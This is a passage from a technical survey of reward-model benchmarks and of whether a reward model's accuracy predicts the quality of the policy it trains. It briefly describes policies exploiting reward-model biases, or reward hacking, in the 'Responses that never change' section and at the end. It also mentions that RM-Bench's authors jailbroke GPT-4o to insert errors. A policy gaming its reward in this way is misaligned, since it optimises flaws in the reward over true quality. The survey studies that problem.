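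The primary studies support a narrower claim than either survey makes. Adding step scores to an answer check can improve a small policy in mathematics, provided the scores can't outweigh the check. PROGRS is the clearest example. It is also evidence against Liu and colleagues' explanation that PRMs lack training data, since it used an existing PRM without retraining it. DeepSeek-R1 shows that developers can train strong reasoning models without a PRM, but it doesn't show that a good PRM wouldn't help. Where no checker exists, developers must choose between a PRM and an ORM. Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference between the two in training, but they used few step labels, easy problems and a method that gave the policy little opportunity to exploit either model.

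## What do reward-model benchmarks measure?

Testing every candidate reward model on a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark first. A benchmark contains prompts, responses that language models or people wrote, and labels that mark the better response or the first wrong step. The meaning of a score depends on who wrote the responses, who labelled them and how the benchmark's developers averaged the results.

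### Pairs of responses

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of responses, mostly from existing datasets, in four sections. Its basic measure is a reward model's accuracy on these pairs.

In the Chat section, the better response often comes from a much stronger language model than the worse one, such as GPT-4 Turbo rather than the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. In Chat Hard, some of the worse responses read well but answer a slightly different question. The Reasoning section pairs working code with buggy code, and reference maths solutions with wrong ones from PRM800K. In most Safety pairs, the better response is a refusal and the worse one is a harmful answer, but 250 of the 740 prompts only sound dangerous, and for those the better response is the helpful answer.

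The four sections have equal weight in the final score, but they differ in size. Reasoning has 1,431 pairs and Chat has 358, so a typical Chat pair counts about four times as much as a Reasoning pair. A fifth section, made of older preference test sets, has half the weight of the others, partly because its labels are noisy. The average can hide a complete failure in one section. In the original ranking, a reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 76.9 overall but 50.7 on Chat Hard, about the same as guessing. SOLAR 10.7B ranked lower, at 74.0 overall, but scored 68.6 on Chat Hard.

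The best model in the RewardBench paper, ArmoRM, scored 89.0, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference team reached 94.1 later in 2024. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says that RewardBench is close to saturation and favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* uses it as one of its two main tests.

A reward model can judge many of the Chat pairs correctly by recognising the polish of a stronger language model. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut by having GPT-4o write both responses. For chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong response. In one pair, the responses differ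 by a single word, with one saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the other entanglement. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Padding the wrong answer with an extra clause raised its score to 4.66.

The single-author rule has an exception in safety, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful response in 284 of the 441 items. In those items, a reward model could again tell the two authors apart. Safety was also the easiest domain, and the overall leader scored 95.7 percent on it.

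Each response in RM-Bench comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per item, which RM-Bench groups by whether style helps or hurts the correct response.

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
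|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model led RM-Bench when the benchmark came out, with an average score of 70.1. It scored 89.0 on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4, so it usually preferred the better-looking wrong answer.

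A reward model can be accurate on the hard comparisons and still have a style bias. SOLAR scored 69.4 on them, higher than any other model in the top 20, but only 57.5 on the easy ones. It seems to give higher rewards to plain, short answers, which is also a style bias. A model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three levels.

RM-Bench's chat domain is also small. The paper's table of statistics lists 129 chat items, although its text gives 183. With 129 independent items and an accuracy of 70 percent, a score has a standard error of about four points. The nine comparisons per item reduce this error somewhat, but chat still counts for a quarter of the average.

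The two benchmarks give conflicting results on which kind of reward model works better. Lambert and colleagues found that policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) generalised poorly as reward models on the older preference sets, where a 70-billion-parameter DPO policy scored 52.8 and the leading scalar models scored above 71. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared DPO policies and scalar models that other researchers had trained on the same four datasets. On RM-Bench, the DPO policies scored higher in every comparison, by 2.0 to 5.3 points, but they scored lower in every comparison when the implicit reward was calculated without the reference model.

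### Choosing the best of several

A developer who uses best-of-N needs a reward model that ranks the best response first, which is harder than picking the better of two. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests both tasks with the same material. Its roughly 3,200 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and cover 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer on a five-point scale after listing five key features that a good answer should have. The team paired answers whose grades differed by less than 2.5 points, which removed the easiest comparisons.

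The pairwise test contains more than 18,000 pairs. To pass an item in the best-of-N test, a reward model has to score the winning response above all of the losing ones, of which there are at least two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model used as a judge, scored 83.8 percent on helpfulness pairs and 70.5 percent on helpfulness lists. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a larger drop on harmlessness, from 66.1 percent on pairs to 29.9 percent on lists. The overall score averages the helpfulness and harmlessness results from both tests, and GPT-4o had the highest at 73.8.

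*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones, except in one special domain. Random guessing scores 25 percent in this format, compared with 50 percent on pairs, so weak reward models have more room to stand out from chance. The format also lowers scores, because a reward model that beats each bad response 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, beats all three 73 percent of the time. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but this drop reflects both harder material and a harder format.

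The team labelled each domain differently. The last column gives the scores of the leader in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters.

| Domain | Prompts | How the team decided which response was right | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the constraint | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item | 77.6 |
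| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The bad responses answer a rewritten prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

The Ties domain has a separate scoring rule because its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. If it gives red 2.0, green 1.6 and grey 1.0, it passes both parts, because the right answers are 0.4 apart and grey is 0.6 below green. If red scored 3.0, the right answers would be 1.4 apart and the model would fail the second part. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from grey to green.

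The final score is the plain average of the six domains, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. Models with nearly equal averages can also have quite different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5 and the reward model PGRM 80.0, but Gemini scored 15.8 points higher in mathematics and 13.7 points lower in Focus.

### Which scores still have room to rise?

*Skill-RM* (2026) reports some of the highest recent scores in a June comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, more than 22 points above the best result in the RM-Bench paper. On RewardBench 2, *Skill-RM*'s own generative judge, built on Qwen3.5-27B, scored 85.0, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1, and a judge built on the larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 82.9. These results come from a research team evaluating its own system, so they may not be the highest anywhere.

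RM-Bench is close to saturation, but RewardBench 2 is only partly saturated. The top model on RewardBench 2 scores so high in Focus and Safety that those categories leave almost no room to distinguish better models, so further progress will show mainly in following precise instructions and in mathematics.

A benchmark's reputation for difficulty can also be out of date. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, from March 2026, describes JudgeBench, a set of pairs for testing factual correctness, as so hard that top reward models reach only about 64 percent. Three months later, *Skill-RM* reported JudgeBench scores of 80.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 85.2 for the judge built on Qwen3.5-122B.

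### Labels, leaks and old responses

Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, which can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues had three people compare 200 pairs sampled from RMB, and the benchmark's GPT-4 labels agreed with theirs on 75.4 percent of helpfulness pairs and 78.0 percent of harmlessness pairs. A reward model that made exactly the annotators' choices would score about 75 percent on helpfulness, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 83.8. Above the mid-seventies, higher scores mostly reflect closer agreement with GPT-4. This might be an improvement if GPT-4 was right where the annotators were wrong, but the benchmark can't show whether it was.

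RewardBench has a similar problem. The same annotators agreed with its labels on 74.8 percent of helpfulness pairs and 72.4 percent of Chat Hard pairs. Agreement was higher, at 89.1 percent, on harmlessness pairs, where the choice is usually between refusing and causing harm.

Even a carefully checked label can reflect a policy choice. In one RewardBench 2 safety item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The benchmark counts the refusal as correct and the three responses that give instructions as wrong. A developer who thinks adults should get this information would want a reward model that fails the item. Malik and colleagues tried to be conservative where users might disagree, but any safety score depends on someone's rules about what to refuse.

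Reused prompts are another problem. RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, and much of that pool comes from public tests of language models, such as AlpacaEval and MATH, so a reward model may have seen a prompt, or a labelled response to it, during training. Malik and colleagues took about 70 percent of their prompts from unreleased human conversations and checked the set for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. They did not measure how many of the older benchmarks' prompts appear in reward models' training data.

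Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 rose together among reward models they trained themselves, but the link was weaker among models from other developers. They suggest that those developers may have tuned their models to the older benchmark, RewardBench, which would raise scores there without making the models better elsewhere.

The responses in these benchmarks also come from older models. RewardBench includes Alpaca, Guanaco and Llama 2, and all of RM-Bench's correct answers come from GPT-4o. A policy in 2026 will rarely make the mistakes in RewardBench 2's Focus section, such as answering a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb by describing its environmental effects. Catching such mistakes is weak evidence that a reward model can catch a subtle error from a much stronger policy.

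### Finding the first wrong step

Benchmarks for process reward models (PRMs) test whether a model can find errors inside a solution. In ProcessBench, the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the benchmark contains solutions by various language models to problems from four sets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The overall score is the average F1 over the four sets.

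The labels stop at the first error because later steps have no clear label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that later steps inherit the error, so it makes little sense to ask whether each is correct on its own. In the problem about Beth's cookies, Response B counts 48 cookies instead of 96, then correctly divides that wrong number by 16.

Most PRMs output a number for each step, so the tester also has to choose a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. If a PRM scores three steps at 0.90, 0.62 and 0.40, a cutoff of 0.5 puts the first error at step three and a cutoff of 0.7 puts it at step two. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the benchmark's original procedure and picks the cutoff that gives the best F1 on the GSM8K part. That part also counts towards the average, so a quarter of the score comes from data used for tuning. *Learning Process Rewards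 via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixes the cutoff at 0.5 for its own model. Results from different papers may therefore differ because of the cutoff rule alone.

Progress among PRMs has been slow. In the September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the strongest model overall was still Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was described in January 2025. General reasoning models do better on ProcessBench. In a table compiled by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini scores 87.9, almost 12 points more than the best PRM. Much stronger reasoning models have come out since, and they may already be close to the maximum score.

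PRMBench covers more kinds of error than ProcessBench. According to Zheng and colleagues, it has more than 6,000 problems with 80,000 step labels, and its solutions average 13.4 steps, against 7.1 in ProcessBench. It reports separate scores for simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, which roughly test whether a PRM detects needless steps, false steps, and subtler faults such as a missing condition, respectively.

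### Two rankings of the same models

Zheng and colleagues' table covers 16 PRMs and three general language models on both benchmarks. The selection below includes the seven PRMs that score highest on ProcessBench.

| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| ACTPRM-X | **76.0** | 66.7 |
| ACTPRM | 75.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 69.5 | 67.7 |
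| RetrievalPRM-7B | 65.8 | **68.9** |
| R-PRM-7B-SFT | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| o1-mini (general model) | 87.9 | 68.8 |

ACTPRM-X ranks first among the PRMs on ProcessBench but fourth on PRMBench. RetrievalPRM, which looks up outside material before scoring a step, ranks first on PRMBench but sixth on ProcessBench.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Between the two benchmarks, it is 0.81 over all 16 PRMs but −0.81 over the six best on ProcessBench, which the benchmarks rank in nearly opposite orders. Adding just the seventh-best model, R-PRM-7B-SFT, changes the negative value to −0.13. Six models are too few to show that a PRM gets worse on one benchmark as it improves on the other.

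The overall correlation is high mostly because early PRMs such as Math-Shepherd's (31.5 and 47.0) scored far below later ones. A developer can use either benchmark to identify a weak PRM, but can't determine which of the leading PRMs is best even by using both. The top six scores on PRMBench span only 3.4 points, so small changes can reorder them.

Some PRMs get quite different results on the two benchmarks. Skywork-PRM-7B is 31.4 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on ProcessBench but only 0.4 behind on PRMBench, partly because Skywork has the best simplicity score of any PRM in the table, 59.6 against Qwen's 52.1. A PRM that learned to find false steps may not have learned to give low scores to true but useless ones, such as a line in the cookie solution that restates the number of people. The simplicity score is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to discourage padding, and ProcessBench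 to one who wants to show pupils where their working went wrong.

Benchmarks for whole responses seem to agree more. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE, and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. But they chose the 17 to cover a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation, as it does for the 16 PRMs. The results don't show whether these benchmarks would agree on the order of the five best reward models.

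### Benchmarks from 2026

Several new benchmarks test reward models on agents, which are language models that use tools such as search engines or databases to carry out tasks. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests PRMs on the individual steps of such tasks. Larger and generally more capable models did better, but the paper concludes that they also need specialised training. The benchmark's main scores come from fixed data, but a separate test uses the reward models to guide a search.

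*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, introduces Plan-RewardBench, where a judge has to choose between two complete attempts at a task. The tasks involve refusing unsafe requests, recognising that no available tool fits, complex planning, and recovering from errors. To make the bad attempts hard to spot, the developers used real failures from several models, rule-based changes to good attempts, and small edits by a language model. All three kinds of judge performed poorly, and did much worse on long attempts.

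These agent benchmarks don't test reward models on the long chains of thought that reasoning models write, and ProcessBench doesn't either, because its solutions are short.

Other new benchmarks cover differences in what people prefer. *RMGAP* (2026) evaluates 24 reward-model configurations on diverse preferences, using pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and ranking consistency. *UXBench Pro* (October 2026) covers multi-turn conversations and criticises earlier benchmarks for mainly measuring correctness or usefulness for alignment instead of what different users want. A reward model that gives every user the same score for the same response can't match the preferences of two users who want opposite things, however accurate it is on RewardBench 2.

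### Responses that never change

None of these benchmark scores measures how a reward model affects a policy trained with it. Suppose two reward models, P and Q, each order 90 of 100 pairs correctly. P's ten errors are on pairs of nearly equal responses, while Q's occur because it overrates any response that ends with a confident summary. A policy trained with Q can learn to end every response that way, and Q will keep rewarding it. The benchmark can't detect this because its responses were written before the training started.

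The lists in RMB are closest to real use because the reward model must choose one response from several. But the candidates come from 14 language models, whereas best-of-N draws them all from one policy, whose responses are more alike and may share the same mistakes. The lists are also short, and a rare response that the reward model badly overrates is much more likely to appear and be chosen when there are hundreds of samples. RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench 2 therefore also compare their benchmark scores with the quality of policies' outputs after selection or training.

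## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, and their true quality is 10, 4, 3 and 2. Three reward models score them.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer of quality 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Score for the answer of quality 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Score for the answer of quality 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
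| Score for the answer of quality 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Quality of the best-of-four choice | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Mean quality after training | 7.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The calculation for the last row starts with a policy that is equally likely to give each answer, so the mean quality is initially 4.75. Training is then assumed to produce the best policy under a drift penalty with a weight of 1, which makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(score).

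Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate. Model 1 ranks the two worst answers in the wrong order, which makes no difference to best-of-four. Model 2 swaps the two best, so the user gets the second-best answer, of quality 4. Model 3 ranks every answer correctly, but its scores are so close together that training hardly changes the policy. Training raises the best answer's probability from 25 percent to 25.4 percent with Model 3 and to 64 percent with Model 1.

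Multiplying Model 3's scores by 100 fixes this case, raising the mean quality to 7.7. But a developer normally applies one multiplier to every prompt, without knowing which prompts the model ranks correctly. The same multiplier applied to Model 2 would put almost all the probability on the answer of quality 4.

Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally and ignores how far apart the scores are. Several teams have measured how much this matters by training policies with many reward models.

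### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Using each model as the gold reward for the other nine gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy models. The team optimised a policy, also Llama 3 Instruct, against every reward model, once by best-of-N and once by PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

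They measured policy quality as the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

share = (gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold reward − starting gold score)

Suppose the gold score starts at 2 and rises to 6 when the policy trains on the gold reward, but only to 5 when it trains on the proxy. The proxy then produces a gain of 3 out of a possible 4, so the share is 0.75.

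The team measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs and tested the policies on the same 2,733 prompts. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, though most readers would call correlations of that size moderate to strong. More importantly, reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Choosing the most accurate reward model gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A score of 1 means the choice always led to the best policy, and always ending up with the second best would give 0.5.

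These correlations are probably higher than a developer would see when choosing among public reward models. The ten models share a base model and training data and differ only in how many labels were wrong at random. Public models also differ in their biases, so one may prefer long answers while an equally accurate one does not.

### What the accuracy test contains

Wen and colleagues also varied the test to see which kind of accuracy best predicts the policy's performance. Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently improve the prediction. For best-of-N, the correlation was 0.64 with those responses and 0.75 with RewardBench's original responses, while for PPO the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61.

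The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more. The most informative pairs matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. The team suggests that PPO optimises harder, so the policy soon writes mostly good responses and it matters more that the reward model can rank those.

The correlation also depends on the prompts. With best-of-N, accuracy on code pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with policy quality on code prompts, against 0.46 for accuracy on mathematics pairs. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality on mathematics was only 0.15. Training on one kind of prompt may change how the policy answers others, which a test divided by subject can't capture. As GPT-4o paraphrased a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation fell steadily with PPO but was less affected with best-of-N.

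Another option is to test each reward model on more responses per prompt. With five responses instead of two, the correlation for accuracy rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the reported margins of error for the two-response test. When the total number of responses is fixed, it is generally better to use fewer prompts with more responses each. When the number of human comparisons is fixed instead, this advantage quickly shrinks for best-of-N and is not significant for PPO.

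The team also calculated what accuracy would predict if a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent random noise, with both following a bell curve. Accuracy would then determine what share of any rise in the proxy score reflects true quality. That share is half at 75 percent accuracy, where the noise varies as much as the true scores, and 80 percent at 85 percent accuracy, where the noise has half their standard deviation. Some of the measured results were far from this prediction. When the gold reward was a model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell even under heavy optimisation. When it was a model trained on 15 percent flipped labels, the gold score fell for nearly every proxy, including some that were about as accurate. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, random noise alone can't explain these falls.

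### A paradox with weak judges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make a stronger claim, that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models, all built on the Longformer model, scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The team varied accuracy by stopping each reward model's training after anywhere from 2 to several thousand steps. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness.

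On all three tasks and at all three policy sizes, the best policies came from reward models with mid-range accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models make the policy overfit.

The evidence for this is weak because of how the team judged the policies. The judges were three other reward models with accuracies of 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent, close to those of the best reward models used in training. A judge that is wrong about 30 percent of the time may fail to detect a small difference between policies, or may reward a mistake that a more accurate reward model would have corrected. The team also compared only the best-performing runs, which gives chance a larger role in which accuracy looks best.

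The proposed mechanism is also inconsistent across tasks. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. Chen and colleagues say each pattern suits its task, but they chose these explanations after seeing the results. The study gives examples where the most accurate reward model didn't train the best policy, but it doesn't establish that there is a best level of accuracy. The team notes that it used a single dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

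### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

The largest comparison covers 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each reward model then picked one response per prompt. Its average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score of its picks. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit.)

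Factuality had the highest correlation with performance on the seven tests among the benchmark's six domains, and the benchmark's mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly. The wide range of scores raises the overall correlation of 0.87, as it does the correlations between benchmarks, so 0.87 doesn't mean that the benchmark can be used to choose between two strong reward models.

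Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, then averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. Reward models that scored low on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies, but the reasonably good ones, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies close to the DPO version's 60.3.

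Some of the highest-scoring reward models fell outside this pattern and often failed to improve the policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model, which shares the same base model but had different post-training. Policy quality also fell sharply when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drift and found the same gap. On other benchmarks too, correlation was good for best-of-N and low for PPO.

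The PPO results may also be better than a developer would achieve, because the team reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A developer with no answer key doesn't know when to stop training. Reporting only the best checkpoint can also hide damage that the reward model does to the policy later in training.

### A benchmark checked against human votes

The experiments above used either another model or a fixed test to judge the policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests reward models with 12 metrics in 12 domains. The paper examines which of these metrics agreed with human votes on policies trained with those reward models.

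PPE has two parts. The human preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on 20 language models, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous language models. Besides accuracy, its metrics measure whether the reward model would rank the 20 language models as people did, and whether it is confident only when it should be. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Its metrics include pairwise accuracy, the best score the reward model reaches as the number of candidates grows to 32, and the score at 32. Best-of-32 selection moves about as far from the starting policy as PPO typically does, so a reward model could realistically pick a response that exploits its errors.

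To test which metrics predict policy quality, the team trained nine policies, each with a different reward model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model labelled its top-scoring response as preferred and another, drawn at random by rank, as rejected. The team trained each policy on its reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where they received 12,190 votes. The correctness score in the table is pairwise accuracy averaged over PPE's five answer-checked tests.

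| Reward model used in training | Correctness score | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

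Each Arena score has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 points either way. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement, and the policy trained with the largest, at 340 billion parameters, came last. On the usual scale for these scores, the 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56 percent of the time. The top two reward models came from a project that shared several members with the PPE team, though users voted without knowing which model was which.

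Accuracy on the human preference data best predicted policy quality, with an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The metrics based on ranking the 20 language models had almost no correlation with policy quality. Accuracy on the correctness data predicted less well than accuracy on human preferences, which isn't surprising, since the outcome was also a vote by Chatbot Arena users. When the team adjusted the outcome for style, the human preference metrics predicted slightly less well and the correctness metrics did equally well.

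RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. But the team had chosen popular reward models that scored highly on RewardBench, so this result applies only to the top of the ranking. When models have similar benchmark scores, small differences in other qualities can easily reverse their order.

Nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.77 from nine cases is roughly 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metric and domain on the same nine policies, so the highest correlation is probably an overestimate. In the table, the correlation between correctness and Arena scores is about 0.6 with all nine reward models but about 0.3 without Athene 70B. The team acknowledges that it tested one base model and that DPO on a fixed set of responses gives the policy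 less opportunity to exploit a reward model than PPO does.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward can train slowly

Model 3 in the opening example ranks every answer correctly but barely changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen in reinforcement learning no matter how accurate the reward model is.

Their argument concerns policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which change a response's probability based on the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. If all the responses the policy is likely to write get nearly the same reward, these gaps are close to zero and the policy's parameters barely change.

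The team measures this with reward variance, which is the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's average reward for the prompt. For the four equally likely answers in the opening example, the variance is 1.25 with Model 1 and 0.000125 with Model 3. The theorem gives a minimum training time for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

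The variance is measured over the starting policy's responses and averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to increases in both the reward model's score and true quality. If the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time becomes ten times longer.

A small change at the start of training doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, because the changes could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues devote most of their proof to ruling this out, by showing that when the variance is low, the changes can only grow slowly.

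A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher reward than all others. It ranks nearly every other pair of responses in the wrong order, but this doesn't matter if the policy learns to write the good response. Another theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. A reward model that separates one policy's responses widely may give nearly equal scores to the responses another policy tends to write.

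The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- Rewards lie between fixed limits, and responses have a maximum length.
- The learning rate is extremely small, and the training algorithm knows the exact average effect of each change instead of estimating it from samples.
- For the two comparisons between reward models, the policy has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt. Learning about one response then teaches it nothing about similar ones, unlike a real language model.

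The bound on training time doesn't need the last assumption and holds for any standard policy that writes one token at a time. But the theorem doesn't cover methods that rescale rewards during training. GRPO, a common variant of policy gradient, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of samples, which would cancel a uniform compression like Model 3's. Rescaling can't help when the compression is uneven, for example when a reward model scores nonsense far below fluent text but gives all fluent responses nearly equal scores.

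Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy from the Pythia family, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The models differed in the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy itself rather than UltraFeedback. They made a sixth model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and put all six on a common scale before measuring variance.

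| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (percent) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75 percent | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50 percent | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25 percent | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0 percent | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

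After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with it, at −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But there were only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy, which lowers the accuracy correlations. They note that the sign of these correlations could differ with other reward models.

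In the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models even improved true quality faster than the gold reward did. But with longer training, true quality stopped rising earlier under the learned models than under the gold reward, and sometimes fell. The theory therefore describes the early stage of training, when speed matters most, and developers often stop after a few passes.

The team also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, including with GRPO. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Higher variance makes the policy change faster, but those changes improve true quality only if the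 reward model is accurate enough.

### Accuracy on the wrong responses

The table also shows how far accuracy can fall when a reward model scores responses unlike its training data. The model that never saw the policy's responses was right on 76.2 percent of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses. Testing the five learned models only on UltraFeedback would rank this one first, although it was the least accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

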